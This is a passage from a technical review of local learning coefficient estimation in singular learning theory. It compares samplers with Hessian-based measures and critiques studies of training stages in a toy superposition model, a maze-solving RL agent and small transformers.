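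Another test rescaled two neighbouring layers of a ReLU network without changing its output. The estimate stayed the same over eight orders of magnitude of rescaling, but this required a separate step size for each layer, calculated from the known rescaling factor. In a trained network, nobody knows the right factors in advance.

Hitchcock and Hoogland point out a weakness in the test on linear networks. Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest LLC among all perfect solutions, but the estimates were for randomly chosen solutions, whose LLCs may be higher. Their own benchmark uses solutions whose LLCs are known exactly. These are the most degenerate solutions of networks with up to about 100 million weights, and more typical solutions of networks with up to about 10,000 weights, because calculating the exact LLC of a typical solution is too slow for larger networks.

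Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical solutions but underestimated the local learning coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Larger steps did not help much and made more chains fail. In networks with about 10 million weights, many SGLD chains diverged at the step sizes where the average error was almost zero. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, which adjust each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. However, both overestimated the coefficient at typical solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why.

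When studying training, the order of the estimates often matters more than their values. For example, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses the estimated LLC to compare a general solution that a transformer approaches early in training with a more specialized one that replaces it. The benchmark therefore also records how often a sampler ranks two networks correctly. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD again did better than the other samplers in the larger networks, and they ranked networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This test is easier than finding a stage boundary, because the benchmark's networks differ in depth, width and rank, while neighbouring checkpoints of one network may have almost the same LLC.

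Hitchcock and Hoogland note that linear networks are also an incomplete test. The learning coefficient of a linear network always equals half the codimension of its solution set, which is not true for w⁴. Success on the benchmark therefore does not show that a sampler measures isolated quartic directions correctly.

For a more realistic test, they estimated the LLC of single attention heads in a four-layer language model by varying only one head's weights at a time. Nobody knows the exact values there, so they could only check whether the estimates were consistent. RMSProp-SGLD gave similar curves over training at different step sizes, but plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD failed outright, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers.

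No theorem yet explains why any of these samplers work on such networks. The usual convergence proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, and this condition fails in linear networks with two or more layers. For example, the loss w⁴ has gradient 4w³, so without localization a step changes w to w·(1 − 2η·nβ·w²), plus noise. Once |w| exceeds 1/√(η·nβ), each step overshoots and lands further out than the last, and the chain diverges. Smaller steps make it less likely that noise will carry a chain that far, but they cannot rule it out.

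### The cost of an estimate

An estimate for the language model uses 20 × 200 = 4,000 minibatch gradients, and one for the regression transformer uses 10 × 5,000 = 50,000. Lau and colleagues trained a nearly identical language model for 50,000 steps with minibatches of the same size, so one estimate for the language model uses about 8 per cent as many gradients as the training run.

The computing time adds up over many checkpoints. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on one A100 GPU to estimate the LLC throughout the language model's training. Lau and colleagues trained their similar model and estimated its LLC once in about 30 minutes on the same type of GPU. Hoogland and colleagues reduced the time to about 2 TPU-hours for each additional run by using fewer chains. The regression transformer took up to 72 CPU-hours per run. Hitchcock and Hoogland needed about 15 minutes on a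 TPU to follow one attention head through training. The hardware differs too much to compare these times directly.

Estimating the LLC seems to take far less computation than finding the Hessian rank from the full Hessian. For the language model, with 3 million weights, computing the full Hessian takes about 1,500 times as many gradient evaluations as the LLC estimate. The difference is much smaller for the regression transformer, which has 50,000 weights. Its full Hessian takes up 10 gigabytes and requires 100,000 gradient evaluations. On a sample of 1,024 sequences, that is only twice the computation of the LLC estimate, not counting the time needed to find the eigenvalues.

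The Lanczos algorithm uses Hessian-vector products without forming the Hessian itself. A run of 1,000 products needs 2,000 gradient evaluations, each over the same fixed sample of data, so the amount of computation depends on the size of that sample.

| Network | Sequences processed per LLC estimate | Sample size for a 1,000-product Lanczos run at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 400,000 | 200 |
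| Regression transformer | 51.2 million | 25,600 |

For the language model, 200 sequences may be too few for a reliable spectrum, and a larger sample would make Lanczos the more compute-intensive method. For the regression transformer, the two methods need the same amount of compute with a reasonably sized sample. Lanczos also has to store its vectors, which take about 12 gigabytes for 3 million weights and 0.2 gigabytes for 50,000.

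A run of 1,000 Hessian-vector products also resolves much smaller eigenvalues than the regression transformer's LLC estimate, which has a cutoff of 1. The LLC sampler is stable only if the largest eigenvalue is below about 200. By the rule of thumb from Meterez and colleagues, about 15 Lanczos steps would reach the cutoff, or 30 if there are large negative eigenvalues. Ten probes of 30 steps need 600 gradient evaluations, compared with 50,000 for the LLC estimate. With the same total compute, each of the 600 evaluations could use about 85,000 sequences.

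The gap between SGLD and Lanczos widens at lower cutoffs. The steepest direction limits the SGLD step size, so the number of steps SGLD needs to spread along a weak direction grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest curvature to the weak one. The number of Lanczos steps grows only as the square root of this ratio. For an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller than the largest, Lanczos needs about 100 steps, while SGLD needs at least 2,500, or about 12,500 to keep the variance along the steepest direction from being more than 25 per cent too high.

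Sampling and Lanczos probes have similar random errors. If 100,000 directions lie well above the cutoff, a single independent sample of the weights estimates twice the LLC with a standard error of about 450, compared with about 420 for one Lanczos probe of a network with a million weights. One probe also gives the soft eigenvalue count at every cutoff it can resolve, while a set of SGLD chains gives it at only one.

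So the LLC does not scale better than the Hessian for counting curved directions. But sampling can capture the contribution of quartic and higher-order terms, which no Hessian method can detect. Subtracting half the soft eigenvalue count from the estimated LLC at the same cutoff would be one way to measure that contribution at a minimum of the loss. This works only if the pull is weak enough and the chains long enough for the samples to reach weights where those terms matter, so the estimate takes more compute and the chains are more likely to escape.

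## A toy model of superposition and a reinforcement-learning agent

In the linear networks, the exact LLC is known, but the plateaus are saddle points, where the LLC is not defined. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a small nonlinear network whose training pauses at local minima, some of which have a known LLC. Researchers have since tried to predict how long the transitions in this network take and looked for similar stages in a reinforcement-learning agent.

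### Six features in two dimensions

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. This one compresses six numbers, called features, into two hidden values. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Anthropic researchers introduced the model in 2022, and Chen and colleagues use a version with very sparse inputs. In each example, one randomly chosen feature is between 0 and 1, and the other five are zero.

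The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the input, W is a 2-by-6 matrix and b is a list of six biases, so the network has 18 parameters. Each feature has its own column of W, which we can draw as an arrow in the plane. If only feature i is active, with value xᵢ, output j is ReLU(xᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bⱼ). Two features therefore interfere if the angle between their arrows is less than 90 degrees, unless a negative bias cancels the effect.

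Chen and colleagues derived a formula for the expected squared error and showed that regular polygons are among its critical points, where the slope is zero. In a k-gon, k columns are arrows of equal length in evenly spaced directions, and the remaining columns are zero. The arrows of the 6-gon have length 1.32, and its biases are −0.62. When one feature has the value 1, its own output is 1.13, its two neighbours wrongly output 0.25, and the other three outputs are zero. In the 5-gon, one feature is not represented, and the wrong output from each neighbour falls to 0.14.

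A variant called 5+ has the same five arrows, but the bias of the ignored feature is 1/12 instead of negative. The network always outputs 1/12 for that feature, the feature's average value. This constant output lowers the loss by (1/12)², or about 0.007.

### Counting the fixed weights

| Critical point | Loss | LLC (λ) | Hessian rank | Estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 14 | 7.7 |
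| 5+ | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 17 | 9.9 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 17 | 9.0 |

At the 6-gon, only rotating all six arrows together moves the weights without raising the loss. That leaves 17 curved directions, so λ = 17/2. At the 5-gon, the sixth output is off for every input. Its bias can take any negative value and its column can be any short enough arrow, so three more weights are free, leaving 14 curved directions and λ = 14/2 = 7. Going from the 5-gon to the 6-gon fixes these three weights and raises λ by 3/2. The 5+ variant also fixes them, with a column of zero and a bias of 1/12.

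Chen and colleagues call these points minimally singular, meaning that the higher-order residual is zero and the LLC is half the Hessian rank. For 5+, they obtained λ from the Hessian, which has 17 positive eigenvalues and one zero eigenvalue. The loss formula gives a curvature of 2 for the newly fixed bias and roughly 0.2 for the two weights in its column, so a threshold of 0.1 would count all three.

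The 5+ variant and the 6-gon have the same LLC and Hessian rank, so neither measure would change if a network moved from the 5+ variant to the 6-gon. Most people would call that move a stage, because the network would reduce its loss by 22 per cent and start to represent a feature whose value it had only estimated before.

### Squares, where the Hessian does not exist

The 4-gon has four arrows of length 1, each perpendicular to its neighbours, and the biases of these four features are zero. Narrowing the angle between two neighbouring arrows makes them interfere, which adds a quadratic term to the loss. If the angle widens, ReLU cuts the unwanted output to zero and the loss stays the same. The second derivative depends on the direction in which the angle changes, so the Hessian rank is undefined. For a version of the network with only four features, Chen and colleagues list LLCs of 4, 4.5,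 5 and 5.5, depending on the side from which the weights approach the 4-gon.

The volume law gives a single value for λ without second derivatives. The four angles add up to 360 degrees, so one can widen only if another narrows, which raises the loss. Changing the lengths or the biases also raises it. The loss therefore grows roughly as the square of the distance in all 11 directions other than the rotation, so λ = 11/2.

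Chen and colleagues do not know the exact value for six features, but the same argument gives one. An unused arrow forms an acute angle with at least one of the four perpendicular arrows, whose biases are zero and so cannot cancel the interference. Only the rotation and the two unused biases are then free, as long as those biases are negative. The other 15 directions give λ = 7.5. In the 4+ variant, one of the unused biases is fixed at 1/12, so λ = 8.

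Both values are above the 5-gon's 7, whereas Chen and colleagues estimated 5.3 for the 4-gon and 5.8 for 4+, well below their 7.7 for the 5-gon. One possible reason is that an unused bias can drift above zero during sampling, which lowers the loss and therefore the estimate. Chen and colleagues discarded any chain in which more than 5 per cent of the samples had a lower loss than the starting point, but a small drop in loss could pass this test.

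### What the training runs did

To make transitions easier to observe, Chen and colleagues started training from noisy 4-gons, often ones in which strongly negative biases had switched off some outputs. Only about a quarter of 30 runs made a transition. Those runs stayed on plateaus near the known critical points, and the loss dropped suddenly between plateaus. In one sequence, the network went from 4+ to the 5-gon and then to 5+. The estimated LLC jumped up at each drop in loss. In another 400 runs, which started from random samples of a Bayesian posterior, lower plateaus also had higher LLC estimates.

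With one sampler setting for all checkpoints, the estimates were negative at the most degenerate squares because the chains moved to weights with lower loss. Chen and colleagues rely on the order of the estimates there, not on their values. The order may also be unreliable, because the exact λ falls from 8 to 7 between 4+ and the 5-gon, by the argument above, while the estimate rises by about 2.

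The move from the 5-gon to 5+ is better evidence for the LLC as a marker. The exact and estimated LLC both rise, and the Hessian rank increases from 14 to 17. The loss falls by only 0.007, a fifth of the drop between 4+ and the 5-gon, so this step would be easy to miss on a loss curve.

Chen and colleagues calculated Hessians at critical points but did not track them during training. When the arrows nearly form a square, the rank could give false signals, because the number of curved directions changes whenever the angle between two arrows crosses 90 degrees. Small fluctuations in the weights would be enough to cause this, even while the network still represents the same four features.

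### A Bayesian switch that training did not make

None of the runs went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which the shape of the loss may explain. While the sixth output is off for every input, its bias and column receive no gradient, so a run can leave the 5-gon only if that output still switches on for some inputs. If the run then reaches 5+, it is at a minimum where the loss rises in every direction except the rotation, so only gradient noise could move it away.

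Bayesian inference does make this switch. The difference in λ is 1.5 and the difference in loss is 0.02055, so the two leading terms of the free-energy formula put the crossing at about 445 examples. The prior favours small weights, and the 6-gon has longer arrows. Allowing for this, Chen and colleagues predicted a crossing at 601 examples. When they sampled the posterior for datasets of different sizes, the 6-gon overtook the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples. (Their stated likelihood has a factor of ½ that their loss leaves out. With that factor, the formula would predict about 1,300.)

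Their sampler also had trouble reaching the 6-gon at larger sample sizes. With 4,000 examples, most chains started near 5+ and rarely left.

The missing move to the 6-gon does not contradict the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which claims only that each transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Chen and colleagues found probable counterparts for all the transitions they saw except two among the most degenerate squares, where the evidence was inconclusive. For most of the squares, however, that analysis relied on estimated LLCs. If λ falls from 8 at 4+ to 7 at the 5-gon, where the loss is also lower, only the prior could make the posterior favour 4+ at small sample sizes.

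### Timing the transitions

The free-energy formula might also help predict how long a transition takes. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction falls exponentially with the height of the energy barrier that the molecules must cross (the Arrhenius law). *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tests a similar rule for neural networks, in which the logarithm of the transition time depends linearly on the change in free energy.

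Lakkapragada trained 60 toy models of superposition for 4,500 steps each and estimated the LLC at 100 checkpoints per run. Lakkapragada counted a stretch of training as a transition if it accounted for at least 10 per cent of the run's total fall in smoothed loss. The fitted line sloped upwards with this method, but downwards with a simpler one that did not use smoothing. The transition times also fell into three clusters, which Lakkapragada attributed partly to the detection method. Lakkapragada called the experiment inconclusive, although a parallel test on modular addition gave a weak downward trend.

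A 10 per cent rule can miss a transition in the six-feature network. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1/3, and a run from there to 5+ lowers the loss by 0.27, so a transition must lower it by at least 0.027 to count. The drop of 0.035 from 4+ to the 5-gon would qualify, but the drop of 0.007 from the 5-gon to 5+ would not. The two transitions would then look like one, with a different duration and change in free energy. Using jumps in the estimated LLC instead would also introduce errors, because the estimates of Chen and colleagues at the 5-gon and 5+ varied by about 1 between chains, compared with an exact step of 1.5.

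The test would have two problems even with perfect detection. The Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier, but Lakkapragada used the difference in free energy between the start and the end, which does not determine the barrier's height. Lakkapragada lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work. The direction of the prediction is also unclear. Under the formula as printed, transition time increases with the fall in free energy, but Lakkapragada counts a downward slope as support.

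### An agent that looks for cheese

Elliott and colleagues applied the LLC to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. Their agent is a mouse that moves through an 11-by-11 grid to find a piece of cheese. A deep convolutional network takes the whole grid as input and outputs a probability for each of the four moves. The reward for reaching the cheese is multiplied by a discount factor at every step. In the main experiment, this factor was 0.98, and the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of the training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

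The regret, the best possible average reward minus the agent's own, replaces the loss. Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly because there are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions.

Training had three main stages. The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally, it took a shortest path to the cheese. The regret stayed nearly level within each stage. Between stages, the regret dropped and the estimated LLC rose, both quickly.

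| Stage | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Towards the corner | 126 | 47 |
| Straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

These averages come from 25 training runs. Elliott and colleagues identified the stages by how close the agent's move probabilities were to each of the three strategies, so the boundaries did not depend on the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues, by contrast, placed theirs at plateaus of the estimated LLC. This difference makes the agreement between Elliott and colleagues' stages and the rises in the LLC more informative. But the regret curve showed the same transitions, so the LLC was not needed to find them.

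The timing of the first transition gives mixed support to the free-energy formula. Across runs with different settings, a linear rule predicted the number of training steps before the mouse began heading for the corner to within about 9 per cent. The transition came later when the discount factor was closer to 1, which fits the formula because a patient agent gains less from a shorter path, and a smaller difference in regret delays the switch. But the transition also came later when the cheese was less often in the corner, a change that Elliott and colleagues expected to make leaving the first stage more worthwhile. The agent skipped the middle stage when the discount factor was 0.99 and the cheese was placed at random in 60 or 70 per cent of episodes.

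During the last stage, the estimated LLC declined gradually in every run, while the regret and the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the agent was learning simpler ways to represent the same strategy.

Another possible explanation is that the regret flattens in many directions without any simplification inside the network. The network uses the softmax function to turn a score for each move into a probability, so a wrong move never has a probability of exactly zero. If the best move leads by a score of z, the chance of a wrong move is roughly proportional to e^(−z), and so are the resulting regret and its curvature with respect to z. Both therefore keep shrinking as training continues to increase z. The published sampler settings correspond to a cutoff of 0.2, so directions whose curvature falls well below this level would drop out of the estimated LLC.

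The main results of Elliott and colleagues include no Hessian statistics, such as the rank, trace or largest eigenvalue. A count of eigenvalues above a fixed threshold could not distinguish the two explanations, because it would fall under both. The whole spectrum at several checkpoints might distinguish them, because growing scores should shrink many eigenvalues together, whereas a simpler representation should remove some and leave most of the others roughly unchanged.

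## Two small transformers with measured stages

For the toy autoencoder and the cheese-seeking mouse, the loss or regret curve already showed most of the transitions. Transformers are a harder test because some of their stages barely affect the loss, and nobody knows their exact LLC or Hessian rank. Researchers have to estimate these quantities and check the estimates against what the network has learned, as Hoogland and colleagues did for a language model and a regression transformer.

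### Two models and two tasks

A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, and its attention heads pass information from earlier positions to later ones. The language model has two layers of eight heads each, no other hidden layers, and 3.36 million weights. It was trained to predict the next token in the Pile, a large public collection of text, using a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Training took 50,000 steps and covered about 5 billion tokens.

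The regression transformer has 51,717 weights in two layers, each with four attention heads and a small feedforward network. Each training sequence is a new regression problem with a hidden vector t of four random numbers. The sequence contains up to eight inputs x, also vectors of four random numbers, each followed by an output y, which is t·x plus noise with variance 0.125. The model predicts each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

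Since t changes with every sequence, the model cannot memorize it and has to infer it from the earlier examples in that sequence. This ability is called in-context learning. A model without it does best by always predicting zero, which gives a mean squared error of 4.125.

### Drawing the stage boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and compute its slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step. They use the logarithm because the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly late in training. They place stage boundaries at steps where this slope is zero or nearly zero.

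| Language model stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 |

| Regression transformer stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in estimated LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 |
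| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.56 |

When the LLC switches between rising and falling, its slope passes through zero. When it only pauses and then continues in the same direction, the slope may never reach zero. In that case, the procedure accepts the flattest point as the boundary if the slope there is below a chosen tolerance. The signs in the tables show that two of the four boundaries in each model are pauses: the ends of LM1 and LM4, and the ends of LR1 and LR3.

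The choice between ordinary and logarithmic time affects only the pauses, because a slope of zero is zero on either scale. The logarithmic slope is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number. If the LLC falls by 1 every 10,000 steps, the magnitude of its logarithmic slope is 0.1 at step 1,000 but 12.6 at step 126,000. The same rate of decline could therefore count as a plateau early in training but not later.

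The stage boundaries also depend on the amount of smoothing and the spacing of the checkpoints. For the regression transformer, the researchers saved 190 checkpoints, 100 of them at even intervals of about 5,000 steps and the rest at logarithmic intervals, so the boundary at step 126,000 is uncertain by at least a few thousand steps. Once the researchers have fixed these choices, the procedure needs no further human judgement.

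The smallest changes are close to the noise. For the regression transformer, repeating the estimates with different sampler seeds gave a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, which is more than the rise of 3.56 in LR5. This somewhat overstates the uncertainty in the rise, because using the same random numbers at every checkpoint makes differences between checkpoints more reliable than single estimates. But the team also found no significant change in the model during LR5.

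Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training with five different seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the data. All five regression transformers went through LR1 to LR5, with very little variation. All five language models went through LM1 to LM4, but in three of them the procedure split LM5 in two. The LLC rises so little during LM5 that small fluctuations can create an extra plateau. All of these runs used the same architecture and kind of data, and the researchers do not claim that other transformers would develop in the same way.

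### What the language model learned

During LM1, the language model learned which tokens tend to follow which. Its predictions came closest to the frequencies of these token pairs around step 900, when the stage ended.

The model then started to use the order of earlier tokens. Transformers get this information from positional embeddings, learned vectors that encode each token's place in the sequence. Setting them to zero barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. During LM2, the model also improved much more at completing common sequences of three or four tokens than it did in general at those positions.

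LM3 and LM4 cover the formation of an induction circuit, which continues patterns from earlier in the text. Suppose the name "Dursley" appears twice and the tokenizer splits it into "D", "urs" and "ley". A head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. At the second "D", a head in the second layer attends to the earlier "urs", because it followed a "D", and raises the probability of "urs" as the next token.

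Two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token during LM3 and LM4, and two second-layer heads learned the matching step during LM4. The model's loss on the 500th token of a text then fell relative to its loss on the 50th, a sign that it was using the context better. The heads that later formed the circuit had already begun to read from and write to the same internal dimensions in LM2, before their attention patterns changed.

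Behaviour supports some of these boundaries better than others. Around the boundary at step 900, the model matches pair frequencies most closely, first uses positions and starts to improve on longer sequences. The boundary between LM3 and LM4 falls in the middle of a gradual increase in previous-token attention, although the second-layer heads start to change after it.

A one-layer language model went through the same three changes at step 900, but its estimated LLC had an additional boundary at step 400 and fell between steps 400 and 900. Hoogland and colleagues did not look closely into the cause. Two models with similar early behaviour can therefore have different numbers of LLC stages.

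### What the regression transformer learned

The regression transformer first learned to predict values close to zero, the best strategy for a model that ignores the earlier examples. The average square of its predictions fell to 0.1 shortly after the end of LR1. During LR2, it learned to estimate the hidden vector from the examples, and the loss fell by 2.21. The loss curve clearly shows where LR2 begins and ends.

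After that, the loss barely changed, but the model became less robust. Its predictions kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on sequences with unusually large inputs.

Many weights also shrank towards zero during LR3 and LR4. Layer normalization standardizes the network's internal values and then multiplies each of 64 dimensions by a learned weight. In the final normalization step, a large fraction of these weights fell to zero, as did many of the output weights that follow them, so the model's predictions came to depend on a handful of dimensions. In LR4, weights in earlier layers shrank too, even though training included no penalty on large weights.

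Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the collapse partly explains the fall in the estimated LLC, because the output becomes insensitive to many weights. They stress that this argument holds only if the weights become exactly zero, and that other causes may contribute.

A model with two weights shows that the exact LLC, λ, need not fall. Let g be the normalization weight of one dimension and a its output weight, so that the prediction depends only on their product. If the best product is s, the loss is (ag − s)². While s is not zero, the Hessian rank at the minimum is 1 and λ is 1/2. If s becomes zero and both weights shrink to zero, the loss is a²g², and the Hessian rank at that point is 0 but λ is still 1/2. A complete collapse would therefore lower the Hessian rank by one for each collapsed dimension and leave the exact LLC unchanged.

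The estimated LLC would fall anyway, because the sampler stays close to the checkpoint, where a²g² is very small. The paper's sampler settings are inconsistent. Some figures imply a localization strength of 67, but a table gives 13.3. If both weights fall from 1 to 0, numerical integration shows that the estimate for each dimension drops from 0.40 to 0.01 at a strength of 67, and from 0.48 to 0.13 at 13.3. Over all 64 dimensions, the estimate would fall by 22 to 25, somewhat less than half of the total fall of 56.4 during LR3 and LR4. In the real network, many other weights feed into each dimension, and the exact LLC could fall if those became irrelevant.

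The free-energy formula allows λ to fall while the loss stays constant, but Hoogland and colleagues point out that a Bayesian posterior would not have concentrated in the less degenerate region to begin with. They suggest the fall may reflect a difference between Bayesian inference and gradient training.

The learning rate could also contribute. It increased steadily until step 250,000 and then decreased, so LR4 includes its peak. A high learning rate makes it hard for the weights to stay in sharply curved regions, which could lower the estimated LLC without changing what the model computes. Training with a constant learning rate would help test this explanation.

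### Two Hessian statistics for the regression transformer

Hoogland and colleagues also used 1,024 sequences to estimate the Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalue throughout the regression transformer's training. They report that these statistics showed only one of the four LLC boundaries.

The curvature and the estimated LLC rose together early in LR2. From about step 20,000, the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising. Both fell in the first part of LR3, but around step 120,000 the curvature started to rise again while the LLC continued to fall.

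Neither statistic counts curved directions, so these results provide little evidence about the Hessian rank. For example, suppose one eigenvalue falls from 1,000 to 500 while 200 others rise from 0 to 1. The trace falls by 300 and the largest eigenvalue by half, yet the Hessian rank rises by 200 and λ by 100. The curvature and the LLC could have diverged in this way after step 20,000, in which case an eigenvalue count would have moved in the same direction as the LLC.

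The comparison also favours the LLC, because the LLC curve defines the boundaries used to judge the Hessian statistics. The paper's appendix describes smoothing and slope calculations for the loss, the LLC and the size of the weights, but not for the Hessian statistics. Applying the same procedure to the curvature would turn its turning points near steps 20,000 and 120,000 into boundaries. The second is close to the LLC boundary at 126,000, but the first falls in the middle of LR2, where the LLC has no boundary.

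Several measurements suggest that something changed there. At about step 23,000, the model stopped getting better at using the later examples in a sequence, though it kept improving on the early ones. Around the same time, its predictions for extremely large inputs began to shrink towards zero. In the second half of LR2, the matrix that encodes the inputs and outputs also partly lost one of its five dimensions. Hoogland and colleagues note that the tests on extreme inputs may reveal more substages in LR2 and LR3. So the peak in curvature may mark a real change that the LLC stages leave out.

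The model's behaviour could provide an independent standard for judging the two measures, but only if researchers choose the tests and determine when behaviour changes before they look at either one. The tests also have to cover the relevant change. The collapse of the normalization weights, for example, is much easier to see in the weights than in predictions for typical sequences.

### A turning point on unfamiliar tasks

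Carroll and colleagues studied a 2.65-million-weight regression transformer whose behaviour has a clear turning point. They drew the hidden vector for each training sequence from a fixed set of M vectors instead of generating a new one each time, which gives the model two good strategies.

The general strategy is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden vector by least squares with a penalty on large values. It works equally well for vectors outside the training set. The specialized strategy is to remember the M vectors and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. With a noise variance of 0.125, a vector that misses one output by 0.5 gets 37 per cent of the weight of a vector that fits exactly, and one that misses by 1 gets 2 per cent. This strategy has the lowest possible error on the training tasks but does worse on new ones.

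For intermediate values of M, the transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the specialized strategy, so its loss on new vectors fell and later rose. The step where this loss was lowest marks the turning point, and finding it does not require the LLC or the Hessian.

The team found the same change without specifying the two strategies in advance. They recorded each checkpoint's predictions on 512 sequences and used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they varied, over training and across models with different M. The second direction corresponded to the difference between the general and specialized strategies, although the first two directions together explained only 27.5 per cent of the variation.

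Carroll and colleagues explain the order of the strategies by a trade-off between loss and complexity. Ridge regression is simpler but less accurate on the training tasks, so the model should use it early in training and the other strategy later, as in the free-energy formula. They report that LLC estimates support this explanation. The transition fits the formula better than LR3 and LR4 do, because the model moves to a more complex solution with a lower loss. An eigenvalue count at the same checkpoints would show whether the Hessian rank also distinguishes the two strategies.

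### The LLC of a single attention head

An LLC for the whole network can hide changes that happen in different parts at different times. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the LLC of each of the 16 attention heads in the two-layer language model by varying one head's weights at a time. They also measured the loss on particular kinds of text, such as computer code.

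To find out what the heads do, the team replaced each head's output with its average value and looked at which predictions got worse. Two heads attended to the previous token, one to the current token, and two were induction heads. The other 11 mainly stored common token sequences, including matching brackets and phrases with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Heads of the same type had similarly shaped LLC curves, and automatically clustering the curves reproduced the types. Among the heads that stored sequences, those with higher final LLCs tended to store more of them.

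At the end of training, the two induction heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text. On code, though, one head's LLC peaked several thousand steps after the other's. Wang and colleagues confirmed the delay by disabling each head in turn and measuring how well the model used its context. In the whole-model LLC, both heads had formed within a single stage.

The LLCs of individual heads may also explain the small fall in the LLC during LM3. The team estimated each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can produce only simpler patterns. During LM3, the LLC of the first-layer sequence-storing heads started to fall, while that of the second-layer heads rose. The second-layer values also started to fall in LM5, but much less. Other tests indicated that first-layer heads lost some of their stored sequences and began to help second-layer heads with more complex patterns,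 such as nested brackets.

The fall in LM3 is not very robust, though. When Wang and colleagues estimated the whole model's LLC on other types of text, the fall flattened out for several types. For others, it ran from about step 5,500 to 8,000 instead of 6,500 to 8,500. Wang and colleagues think the difference is more likely due to raising the sampler's inverse temperature, nβ, from 23 to 30 than to the text. If so, a modest change in one setting can move a stage boundary by 1,000 steps.

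### Hessian statistics for the language model

Wang and colleagues also tracked the Hessian's trace during the language model's training. The trace marked the ends of LM1 and LM3 but did not separate LM2 from LM3. After LM4, it kept rising while the LLC mostly levelled off. The trace matched the LLC stages better in the language model than in the regression transformer, so its poor result in the regression transformer may not carry over to other models.

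Traces for individual heads partly distinguished the types of head, but the curves were noisy and their peaks were hard to identify. The trace was easier to use in practice than the LLC because its results depended little on the number of text samples and random vectors, whereas the LLC's settings needed careful tuning. The trace of the Fisher matrix gave a similar but noisier curve.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues tried to track the approximate Hessian rank using the Chebyshev method of Ubaru and colleagues. One version counted eigenvalues above a fixed threshold of 500, in a model whose largest eigenvalue reached about 5,000. The other counted those above 7 per cent of the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint. The fixed-threshold count somewhat resembled the trace but barely changed early in training, and the other count had no clear interpretation. Neither showed the stage boundaries.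 Wang and colleagues call the results inconclusive because the two versions disagreed and they could not tell whether they were measuring the rank accurately.

Both thresholds give good reason for that doubt. A threshold of 500 excludes all but the steepest directions, so the result is far from a count of nonzero eigenvalues. With the moving threshold, a rise in the largest eigenvalue can lower the count by pushing other eigenvalues below the threshold, even if they have not changed.

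The polynomial that approximates the step from 0 to 1 is also a problem, because it had degree 100 and had to cover the whole range of eigenvalues. Most of the model's 3.36 million eigenvalues are probably close to zero, where the polynomial should also be zero. If it is 0.001 too high there, these eigenvalues add more than 3,000 to the count. Such an offset could explain why both curves changed so little relative to their overall level. The moving threshold's distance from zero was only about twice the smallest difference that a polynomial of this degree can resolve.

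The estimates also used three text samples and one random vector per checkpoint. Meterez and colleagues resolved much smaller eigenvalues in a larger language model, but they needed 1,200 Lanczos steps and 10 million tokens. The failure of this rank estimate is therefore weak evidence against the Hessian rank as a marker of training stages.

### What the rank bounds allow

The general bounds that the Hessian rank places on the LLC are too wide to replace a measurement. For a transformer with 50,000 weights and an assumed rank of 1,000, the exact λ can be anywhere from 500 to 12,750. That range is about 80 times as wide as the largest change in any stage, the rise of 149 in LR2.

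Knowing some of the flat directions barely lowers the upper limit. The regression transformer's output layer produces five numbers, but the loss depends on only one, so 260 weights have no effect on the loss. Excluding them lowers the limit by only 65.

The assumed rank also shows how far the estimated LLC may be from the exact one. The estimate rose by about 170 from the start of training to its peak at the end of LR2. If it started near zero, an exact rank of 1,000 would make the true λ at least 500, around three times the estimate. Such a gap would not be surprising, since directions with weak curvature add little to the sampler's estimate. But the estimate may instead be accurate, in which case the exact rank at the peak is at most about 340 and more than 51,000 directions are flat.

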